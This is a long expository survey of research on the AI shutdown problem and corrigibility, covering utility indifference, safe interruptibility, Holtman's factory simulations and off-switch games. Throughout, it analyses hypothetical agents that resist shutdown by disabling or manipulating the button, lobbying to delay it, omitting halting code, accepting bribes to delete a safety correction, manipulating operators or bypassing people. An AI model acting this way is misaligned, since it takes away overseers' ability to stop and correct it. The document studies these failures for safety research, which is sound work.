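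In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) offers a better answer to the worry that an aversion may be too weak. The agent's utility function has separate parts for deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In a game with one round, the agent gains by waiting for a person's decision and loses by disabling the switch or turning itself off. The task can't outweigh these incentives because its utility is limited. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 units, disabling the switch can improve the result by at most 20, so a loss of 21 is always enough to deter it.

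Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, a term for ranked utilities in which a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. But the agent in the theorem maximises a weighted sum of the five parts, so it is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Thornley's First Theorem does not apply to it because it has preferences about what it does to the switch. Its designers still need to recognise everything that counts as disabling the switch.

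This is compatible with another of Nayebi's results, that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a certain class of environments. In those environments, being off always earns 0 and every catastrophic state earns a positive reward, so an agent that has caused a catastrophe does better by staying on. The environments also contain an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The result shows a problem with rewards like these, but it doesn't cover a utility function that makes catastrophe worse than being off.

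Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon have also proposed lexicographic utilities. *The Law of Stop* notes that their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the machine moves to a safe state. Truly lexicographic preferences violate continuity, but none of Thornley's theorems assumes continuity, so ranking utilities isn't enough to escape them. The highest-ranked utility also has to make the agent care about tampering, or the design has to violate some other condition.

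Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It compares two actions by how each would turn out if shutdown came after one step, after two steps and so on. Suppose blocking the button delays shutdown but loses some utility at the first step. For any given time of shutdown, the agent would do better not to block the button, so it doesn't.

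Thorstad thinks this sacrifices a lot for safety. An agent with no preference between long and short histories may pass up a chance to run for longer, even when it could do far more good with the extra time. He thinks such a sacrifice seems necessary because of an overly pessimistic view of why agents resist shutdown.

### Indifference and sensible bets

Refusing to influence the button and otherwise pursuing a goal well look like compatible requirements. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that one natural way of stating them leads to a contradiction. Suppose we want an agent to be indifferent to some event, such as a press of its button. Audere considers two conditions:

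- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected utility than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever it does to the event's probability.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can bet on the winner, but its designers don't want it to care who wins. It must send its bet by a courier, who is such a persuasive pacifist that whichever country he visits has only a 10 per cent chance of winning. A correct bet pays 1 unit. The courier charges 0.1 units to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

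| Courier visits | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, then by sensible betting the agent prefers to bet on Southland rather than Northland, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. By weak indifference, it would rather send that bet to Southland, which saves the fee whoever wins. But if the courier goes to Southland, then by sensible betting the agent prefers to bet on Northland. By weak indifference, it would rather send that bet to Northland. This is the option it rejected at the start, so its preferences are circular.

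Expected utility maximisers never have circular preferences, so none can satisfy both conditions in every situation. An agent that maximises the payoffs in the table violates weak indifference. It pays the fee because the courier's visit ruins the chances of the country it is betting against. If the event is a press of the shutdown button, the agent is paying to influence the button. The self-adjusting design in *Corrigibility* instead violates sane pure bets, and would accept terrible odds on a bet that nobody will press its button.

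The proof rules out a consistent ranking of every option, but it doesn't always force an agent into a bad choice. If the agent can toss a coin to decide between the two bets worth 0.8, it still expects 0.8 and leaves each country with an even chance of winning. Neither condition ranks any other option above this one.

It does apply to Thornley's proposal, though. An agent that prefers whatever does better for each possible time of shutdown satisfies a version of weak indifference. Unless its preferences are circular, it must sometimes fail to prefer the better of two bets. Giving up Completeness makes this possible, because the agent can have no preference between the two. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* instead avoids circular preferences by forbidding every action that affects the chance of the button being pressed, so the agent never has to choose between actions like those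 in the example.

### What a request changes

Thornley's First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad argues that the theorem is therefore a poor guide to the emergencies people worry about, in which somebody presumably would ask. He adds a step to the model in which a person may request a shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. The request can change both the agent's beliefs and the histories it compares.

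The greenhouse robot cared about the family, so it preferred to be off once its owner's request made it suspect a problem with its pesticide. A machine that cares only about discovering facts could believe a similar warning and still keep running. It might consider a catastrophe no worse than being off, because it would make no discoveries in either case.

The robot's change of mind is consistent with the First Theorem, which predicts that a machine that comes to prefer shutdown will try to get the button pressed. Thornley counts this as a failure, but Thorstad doesn't think it is necessarily bad for a machine to encourage people to stop it before it causes a disaster. Thorstad is also interested in the narrower question of whether a machine would obey when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

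The request also becomes part of the history, so an agent that respects people's wishes may object to tampering with its button only after somebody has asked it to stop. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem does not apply to it.

However, a dislike of disobedience isn't quite enough. Suppose running is worth 10 units, being off is worth 0, and the agent loses 20 by defying a request to stop. If someone asks it to stop, it will obey. But if it expects a request with probability one half, it can gain 5 units on average by making itself unreachable. Thorstad's version of the problem requires that agents not prevent requests, so the agent would have to care about what people want even when they can't say so.

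An agent that treats requests purely as evidence doesn't have this incentive. If people may know something that would make it want to stop, it does better by its own standards to hear from them. But, like the greenhouse robot, it will stop only if it trusts the warning and cares about the harm. Thorstad draws support from models in which a machine learns what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that such machines may disobey a shutdown command when they have the wrong model of people's values. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine that maximises people's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

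Thorstad accepts that defenders of the theorems could assume that machines will be badly confused about morality or largely indifferent to human preferences, but he objects that they need to argue for this. Thornley argues that it is difficult to build a machine that always does what we want, but a machine could fall well short of that and still heed an emphatic warning that it was about to destroy humanity. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but isn't going to eat him. Designers only need to train a special aversion to tampering if the machine would otherwise ignore such warnings.

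He is right that the theorems don't establish this. But people want a shutdown button mainly in case training has given a machine the wrong values, so it is only partly reassuring that a machine with good values would stop when asked. His objection is still more than a truism, because the values it requires don't have to be very good. A machine could be selfish, careless and mistaken about many things and still care enough about human survival to stop.

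## Utility functions designed to make an agent ignore the button

Designers could make the payoff for shutting down adjust automatically, instead of fixing it in advance, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses its button. This approach, called utility indifference, goes back to a 2010 paper by Stuart Armstrong.

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard who will blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that planned to take over would normally disable the guard or the explosives first. Armstrong assumes that nobody understands the AI's utility function well enough to remove its reasons for taking over, so he only tries to make it leave the explosives alone.

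In the forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a takeover that leaves the guard alone has a 1 per cent chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. A takeover in which the AI controls the guard has a 2 per cent chance of failing, because more can go wrong. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 units to the AI, cooperating with people 60, and failure 0. If the guard presses the button, the explosives go off 99 per cent of the time.

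| The AI's plan | If an explosion is worth 0 | If an explosion is worth as much as a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60 | 60 |
| Take over and control the guard | 98 | 98 |
| Take over and leave the guard alone | 0.99 | 99 |

With the corrected utilities, the AI still tries to take over, but it ignores the guard and the explosives almost certainly destroy it. But because the corrected AI is indifferent to the explosives, they no longer deter it. If the AI couldn't control the guard, the original version would cooperate, since 60 is more than 0.99, while the corrected version would still attack.

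Real outcomes wouldn't have such neat values, so Armstrong gives a general rule. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when the explosives either go off or fail to. Let U₁ be the average utility, weighted by probability, of the worlds in which they go off, and U₀ the average for the worlds in which they don't. If *u* is the original utility function, the new one is:

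- *u* in every world without an explosion
- *u* − U₁ + U₀ in every world with one.

The new average for the worlds with an explosion is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀. If the explosives go off with probability *p*, the agent's expected utility after that history is *p*U₀ + (1 − *p*)U₀ = U₀, which does not depend on *p*. This is true for every history leading up to the event, so the agent makes the same choices beforehand whatever *p* is.

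Comparing only worlds with a shared history is essential. Armstrong first thought of comparing all worlds with an explosion to all worlds without one, but Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two without an explosion are worth 2 and 0, and the two with one are both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each world with an explosion. If the agent then learns something that rules out the second world in each pair, it compares 2 with 1 and again wants to prevent the explosion. When the worlds share a history, nothing the agent learns before the event can rule out some of them but not others.

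In the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter observed that the agent would essentially act as if it were certain the explosives wouldn't go off, and Armstrong agreed. The commenter doubted that this would help much, because people might have other ways to stop the AI, so it would behave well until it could defeat all of them. Armstrong replied that the AI might at least spend time on the other defences first.

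Designers could get the same behaviour by making the AI believe that an explosion is impossible. Armstrong preferred to change its utilities, because an intelligent machine might work out that someone had tampered with its beliefs, and why. But both methods require access to the right part of the machine. Another commenter thought that an advanced AI might not store its utility function as a separate piece of code, in which case designers would have nothing to correct.

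### The same idea with a shutdown button

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea to agents whose utility function changes. Soares and colleagues then applied a variation of it to their three-step model of a shutdown button. If someone presses the button, their agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction, which depends on its first action:

correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if someone does.

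In the earlier example, the agent got 10 units of normal utility if it left its programmers alone and 9 if it manipulated them. The correction makes a button press worth 10 after the honest action and 9 after either kind of manipulation. The agent therefore leaves the programmers alone, because it expects 10 from honesty and 9 from manipulation, whatever the payoff for shutting down and however likely a press is.

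Soares and colleagues prove this in general. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is a constant, so the agent picks the action that scores highest on its shutdown utility function (Theorem 3). Before any press, it ranks its first actions by the normal utility it expects if nobody presses, so it won't give up any of that utility to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). The agent therefore acts exactly like an ordinary maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

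Such an agent ignores the button, but that doesn't make it cooperate with the people who might press it. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least to tell its programmers. This agent would do neither if reporting the fault took even a second away from its task, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button and so has no reason to put any effort into protecting it.

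### Machines that don't stop

Suppose the agent is running a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra time and lower its normal utility from 100 to 99.9. If someone presses the button and the machines carry on, its shutdown utility is −1,000.

| Software | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if someone presses | Correction | Total if someone presses |
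|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Machines carry on | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent always leaves out the halting code, no matter how little this saves or how much harm it does (Theorem 6). The correction subtracts the expected shutdown utility, so it fully compensates the agent for any disaster that would follow a button press.

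The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that an agent able to rewrite itself would not retain its shutdown function, because although losing it would be disastrous if someone pressed the button, the correction would rise to compensate. The article suggests, as a rule of thumb, never putting a minus sign in front of a utility function.

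Tuning the correction won't easily solve this, because two of the 2015 requirements conflict. An agent that only maximises normal utility until someone presses the button can't spend any time making sure that everything it builds will stop. Designers would have to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up for this assurance. Soares and colleagues point out that "at all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

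### Ten units instead of five

In another failure, the agent gets 10 units of normal utility if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It expects 5 if it just watches, but it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm. It would still build the arm if doing so reduced its utility by 4 units, since the remaining 6 is more than the 5 it expects without the arm.

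This is consistent with the result that the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. The agent gains from the arm because the arm ties the press to bad luck. The agent acts as if it had learned that the button won't be pressed, and with the arm in place, that would be strong evidence that the coin had landed well.

The trick works with much longer odds. An agent could stake everything on a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people press it. Conversely, if its programmers tend to shut it down after events that it regards as good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

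Someone raised a similar objection to Armstrong's original proposal, with an example involving a lottery ticket and suicide. Armstrong answered that an agent holding a losing ticket can only trigger the detonator. The explosives may go off or fail, but the ticket has lost either way, so the correction makes an explosion worth no more than surviving with a losing ticket. The objector accepted this answer.

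Armstrong's answer requires both results to remain possible after the agent triggers the detonator, which is one reason he recommends a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change. In the coin example, the arm always works, so after tails there is no world without a press to compare against, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. Armstrong's design avoids this problem because the explosives will occasionally fail.

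The coin example shows that an agent can be indifferent to its button and still misuse it, so indifference isn't sufficient to solve the shutdown problem. It isn't necessary either, according to the forum post about the agent built from a list of forbidden actions. If that agent gets ½ instead of 1 for behaving correctly in histories where nobody presses the button, it does better when someone presses, so it is no longer indifferent. But every first action except the best permitted one is still worth 0, so the agent behaves as before and meets the same requirements.

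### Learning from interruptions

The agents discussed so far calculate what would happen if the button were pressed. A reinforcement learning agent may instead learn from experience that certain actions lead to interruptions, and start to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to switch it off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns no more than 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner would prefer it to bring in the boxes.

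Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary switch to a different policy, such as standing still, rather than as an event in the agent's environment. They call a learning agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again.

They show that an agent can't have this property if it takes interruptions into account when choosing the best policy. In their example, the agent can take either a safe action that earns 0.9 per step or a route that earns 1 per step but exposes it to interruptions. With a discount factor of 0.5, the safe action is worth 1.8 and the other route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the second route is worth less than 1.75, so the agent takes the safe action to avoid them.

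Whether a learning agent avoids interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose a robot goes down a corridor to a room where its best action is worth 10, but the operator usually stops it there, so it gets nothing.

- **Q-learning** values the corridor by the best action available in the room, whatever the robot actually does there. The robot goes on treating the room as worth 10, so it is safely interruptible.
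- **Sarsa** values the corridor by the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced stop. The robot learns to avoid the corridor. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to the algorithm fixes this.

They also prove that a version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would inevitably resist shutdown.

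The result for Q-learning requires that the robot can get from any state to any other and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem therefore covers repeated, temporary interruptions, but not a permanent shutdown that ends learning. The robot must also sometimes ignore the button early on, because a robot that always stopped at a certain spot would never learn what lay beyond it. The chance that a press works must rise towards 1 as learning continues. The button is therefore less reliable while the robot is inexperienced, which may be when a designer needs it most.

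According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), newspapers were misleading when they described the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI, because a kill switch is easy to install and the difficulty lies in training an agent not to avoid it. Arbital doubts that the method will extend to more general AI. Q-learning is safely interruptible because it assumes that it will always take the best action later, so it can't anticipate an interruption. A machine that modelled the world well enough to predict what its off switch does would probably not make that assumption. Orseau and Armstrong also don't consider agents that can modify themselves.

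### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Holtman returns to agents that foresee everything and tries to meet all five of the 2015 requirements. His simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. It earns 2 units for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, each petrol car loses it 2 units. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

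If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step. An uncorrected agent lobbies for a delay whenever it has any influence, and with enough influence it delays the press past the end of the simulation. Holtman found that raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 removed the incentive to lobby. With a reward of 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and with 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

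His solution is to give the agent a one-time reward when someone presses the button. This equals what the agent could have expected to earn from then on under the old rewards, minus what it can expect under the new ones. If those figures are 120 and 60, it gets 60. With this correction, the agent didn't lobby at any of the levels of influence he reports, from very weak to very strong. The correction also seems to remove the incentive in the coin example, because it is calculated from the state of the world when someone presses the button. If the coin has already landed tails, the agent gets only what it would have earned with tails.

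The corrected agent still plans as if nobody will press the button. On the sixth step, it stopped work to build a better petrol line when given the option, although it knew that the button was about to be pressed and that it would never use the line. It also refused to give up a single car early on to prevent a fault that would later end its production of electric cars. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 units for any situation in which an agent working under the new rewards could no longer earn some minimum amount. The agent then prevented the fault. When it built a second petrol line run by another machine, it chose a machine that would obey a stop signal.

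The penalty doesn't cover everything the agent might build. A separate machine that makes only petrol engines could carry on after the button is pressed, because the new rewards count only whole cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want to be able to stop their helpers, since their own plans may change. That is plausible for helpers the agent may need to redirect, but it may never want to interrupt the ones people most need to stop.

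Holtman proves that the agent is corrigible in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, and his simulations include universes outside that class. In one, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses a bribe of four cars but accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. A much larger penalty would cause other problems, such as elaborate defences against meteorites and a willingness to pay anyone who threatened to alter the rewards.

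A more ordinary weakness concerns the button itself. Holtman let the agent press or disable it on the third step, and either action slightly affected production in that step.

| Effect of tampering on production | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent fewer cars | Leaves the button alone |
| No change | Is indifferent |
| 1 per cent more cars | Presses or disables the button |

The correction removes the agent's reasons to care whether someone presses the button, but not any other reasons to interfere with it. Holtman recommends ensuring that tampering always takes substantial resources. For example, the agent could run on its normal rewards only while it receives signed messages from a control centre, so people could "press the button" by stopping the messages. He also reports later finding an agent that met every requirement on the list but was still less corrigible than people would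 like.

### Someone who knows when to press

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt examine what indifference does for the person giving the instructions. They confirm that it removes the agent's incentive to control whether it receives a shutdown request. To be sure of benefiting from such an agent, though, the person needs three further things:

- Obedience: the agent, along with anything it has built, shuts down when asked.
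- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.
- Caution: shutting down does no harm on balance, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Utility indifference doesn't guarantee any of these. Carey and Everitt prove that it makes the agent obey the requests that actually arise, which is weaker than what they want, and they have to assume most of the rest. They assume that pursuing the normal goal happens to leave the person vigilant and never destroys the agent's ability to obey. The heavy machinery violates the second assumption, because the agent may be willing to stop everything when someone presses the button but no longer able to.

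One possible repair gives the two cases fixed weights, so that the agent plans as if the chance of a press were always 25 per cent. Arbital shows that this brings back the coin problem on a larger scale. If an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth, the agent can commit itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a collision had fallen to 25 per cent, although the real chance is still 99 per cent.

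Jessica Taylor's causal indifference avoids this by having the agent evaluate its actions as if something outside its control set the button. Setting the button this way doesn't affect the asteroid or the coin, so the agent gains nothing by tying a press to bad luck. The agent also plans for both a press and no press. With equal weights, software that halts the heavy machinery is worth 99.9 + 0, and software that doesn't is worth 100 − 1,000, so the agent writes the halting code.

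Cutting the link between the button and its causes can make the agent prepare badly for a press. If people usually press the button during fires, an agent preparing for a press should also prepare for a fire, but this one prepares for a press on an ordinary day. Arbital suggests that such an agent might misbehave because it can't take into account the real correlation between presses and their causes.

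Causal indifference doesn't make the operator vigilant, either. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that gets a small reward for manipulating its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown when one is needed. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever the operator says, which leaves the operator worse off on average than if the agent had shut down. The agent manipulates the operator to get the reward and is indifferent to whether this prevents the request.

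Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the agent's reward while requiring it to be obedient, be cautious and leave the person vigilant. If any policy satisfies all three constraints, the algorithm finds one. But checking whether the person is vigilant requires knowing when a shutdown would be better for them, which depends on their utility function. As Carey and Everitt admit, designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a button.

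## Game models of agents uncertain about their utility function

Designers who don't know people's utility function well enough to write it down could still build a machine that tries to maximise it. The machine would have to treat what people do, including reaching for its off switch, as evidence about what it should do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a machine can have a reason to leave the switch alone, even if nobody adjusts its utilities or penalises it for tampering.

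### Acting, switching off or asking

The game has a robot, a person and one proposed action. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot wants U to be as high as possible but knows only how likely each value is.

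Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

In general, a perfect person replaces U with whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

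E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example it is 6 − 2 = 4, which is the 40 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 10. Decision theorists have a general theorem of this kind, which says that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it well.

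Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if it can learn from the person's decision. Suppose the action is worth 2 on average, and lightning, which is unrelated to the action's value, would switch the robot off 40 per cent of the time if it waited. Waiting would then be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would act. An agent that can't learn anything more about its utility function can replace the possible values with their average and behave as if it were certain.

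The robot is still an expected utility maximiser. It prefers to give the person the choice of switching it off, whereas agents with utility indifference at best don't care whether anyone does.

### How reliable the person must be

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

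Waiting is the better choice only if *e*, the person's chance of being wrong, is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the robot is wrong to think the action is good. When gains and losses are equal, a robot that would otherwise act should wait exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for waiting to be better than acting.

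| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect person | Waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time | Best choice in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | Either |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

When the robot is certain of its utility function, even a person who never makes mistakes can't improve its decision, so it is indifferent between waiting for them and acting. Any chance of human error then makes it prefer to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, as an example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

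They also model a person who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the person is wrong about 12 per cent of the time when 10 units are at stake, and about 45 per cent of the time when only 1 unit is. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

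σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's approval to U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term makes up for this loss if the robot is unsure enough and the person's decisions depend strongly enough on what the action is worth.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) does not assume the bell curve or this particular pattern of mistakes. It reduces the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's reliability in each case. The robot prefers waiting to acting if the harm it expects the person to prevent is greater than the benefit it expects the person to block.

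When gains and losses are unequal, comparing error rates isn't enough to decide whether a robot should wait for a person's decision. Suppose an action has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50, so acting has an expected value of 0.49. A person who errs 5 per cent of the time prevents an expected loss of 0.475 and blocks an expected gain of about 0.05, which makes the expected value of waiting about 0.92. The robot therefore waits, even though the person is wrong five times as often as it is.

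The five numbers are sufficient only if the person's mistakes don't depend on how good or bad the action is. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 units with equal probability, and the person blocks half of those worth 1 but none of those worth 19. The person blocks a quarter of the good actions, so the formula subtracts a quarter of their average value of 10, which is 2.5 units. The actual loss is only 0.25 units, because every blocked action is worth 1. The formula can therefore overstate the loss when people, as in the earlier model, make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

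A robot made as uncertain as possible would no longer know which action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem that way. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Exaggerating its uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

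They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In the first example, waiting for a person who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5, while consulting a source that errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 5.5. The robot would bypass the person because it is uncertain about U and the other source is more accurate.

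### A mistake in the reward function

The theorem about waiting assumes that the robot's beliefs about what people might value are reasonable. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens when programmers make an error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a reward function that only the person fully knows.

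Carey's machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. A machine with this error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, and an order to shut down gives it evidence about θ's value. But it ignores the order because the risky action looks better to it than shutting down for every value of θ. There is a 5 per cent chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in the other cases, the person is better off not using the machine.

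Forcing the machine to obey shutdown orders fixes this. The person can ask for the safe action, then shut the machine down if it does something else. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But the faulty version will avoid the situation in which the order takes effect if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the correctly programmed version shut down too, so it does no work. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which works if avoiding the shutdown button slightly reduces the machine's reward but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward.

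Carey concludes that a machine relying on uncertainty alone would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is hardly feasible. A shutdown mechanism should depend on something smaller, such as a single module that programmers have checked carefully. The sign error is an artificial example, but people want an off switch largely because programmers make mistakes they haven't thought of.

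### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The robot can have a reason to bypass the person even without such an error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) still assumes that the person is rational and that both players want the same outcome, but gives each player private information.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the robot knows which version the deletion code is written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

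| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person doesn't know which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. Always asking is therefore worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

The robot does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It bypasses a perfectly rational person, and both benefit on average, although the old code sometimes fails on version 2.0.

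If the robot could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations. Always asking would then be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the robot would have no reason to bypass the person. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot never has a reason to bypass the person when the person knows, or can learn from the robot, everything relevant that the robot knows. If instead the robot knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask.

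The robot may ask less often when the person becomes better informed. In another version of the example, a person who can see only the first digit of the version number gets the best results if the robot always asks. When the person can see the full number, the robot should run one kind of code without asking and ask only about the other kind, because the person now makes better decisions about that kind. Letting the robot send a few more messages can also make it ask less, unless it can send enough to share everything it knows.

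These robots ask less only because asking less raises the payoff they share with the person. If that payoff captures everything the person cares about, the person seems to have little reason to object. But designers may have left something out, such as a wish to be consulted, and then a higher payoff would no longer be a good reason to bypass the person.

Asking may also take up time or attention. As Garber and colleagues note, Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the original result requires human feedback to be free. In the earlier table, a robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.1 units by consulting a perfect person, so it won't ask if the time or attention is worth more than that.

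### Why deference is not guaranteed

The theorem about free information also rests on assumptions about how the robot reasons. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that advanced machines may not satisfy these assumptions, and so may not always want to learn what people prefer.

A machine that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes can have a reason to turn down free information, because misleading evidence could persuade it to do something harmful. So can a machine that uses ranges of probabilities when it has too little evidence for exact ones. But neither is an expected utility maximiser in the usual sense, so these cases don't show that expected utility maximisers would avoid learning.

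Another of Neth's arguments does apply to them. The theorem assumes that an agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly, by a rule called conditionalization. Following this rule exactly can take an impractical amount of computation, and any physical machine might malfunction. If an agent assigns even a small probability to updating incorrectly, refusing free information maximises its expected utility in some situations. Neth doesn't estimate how common these situations are.

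Neth's other main objection is that people can send misleading signals. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is worth 40 on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average, and a 10 per cent chance that she wouldn't, in which case it is worth −5 on average.

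If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, slightly more than booking without asking. But suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

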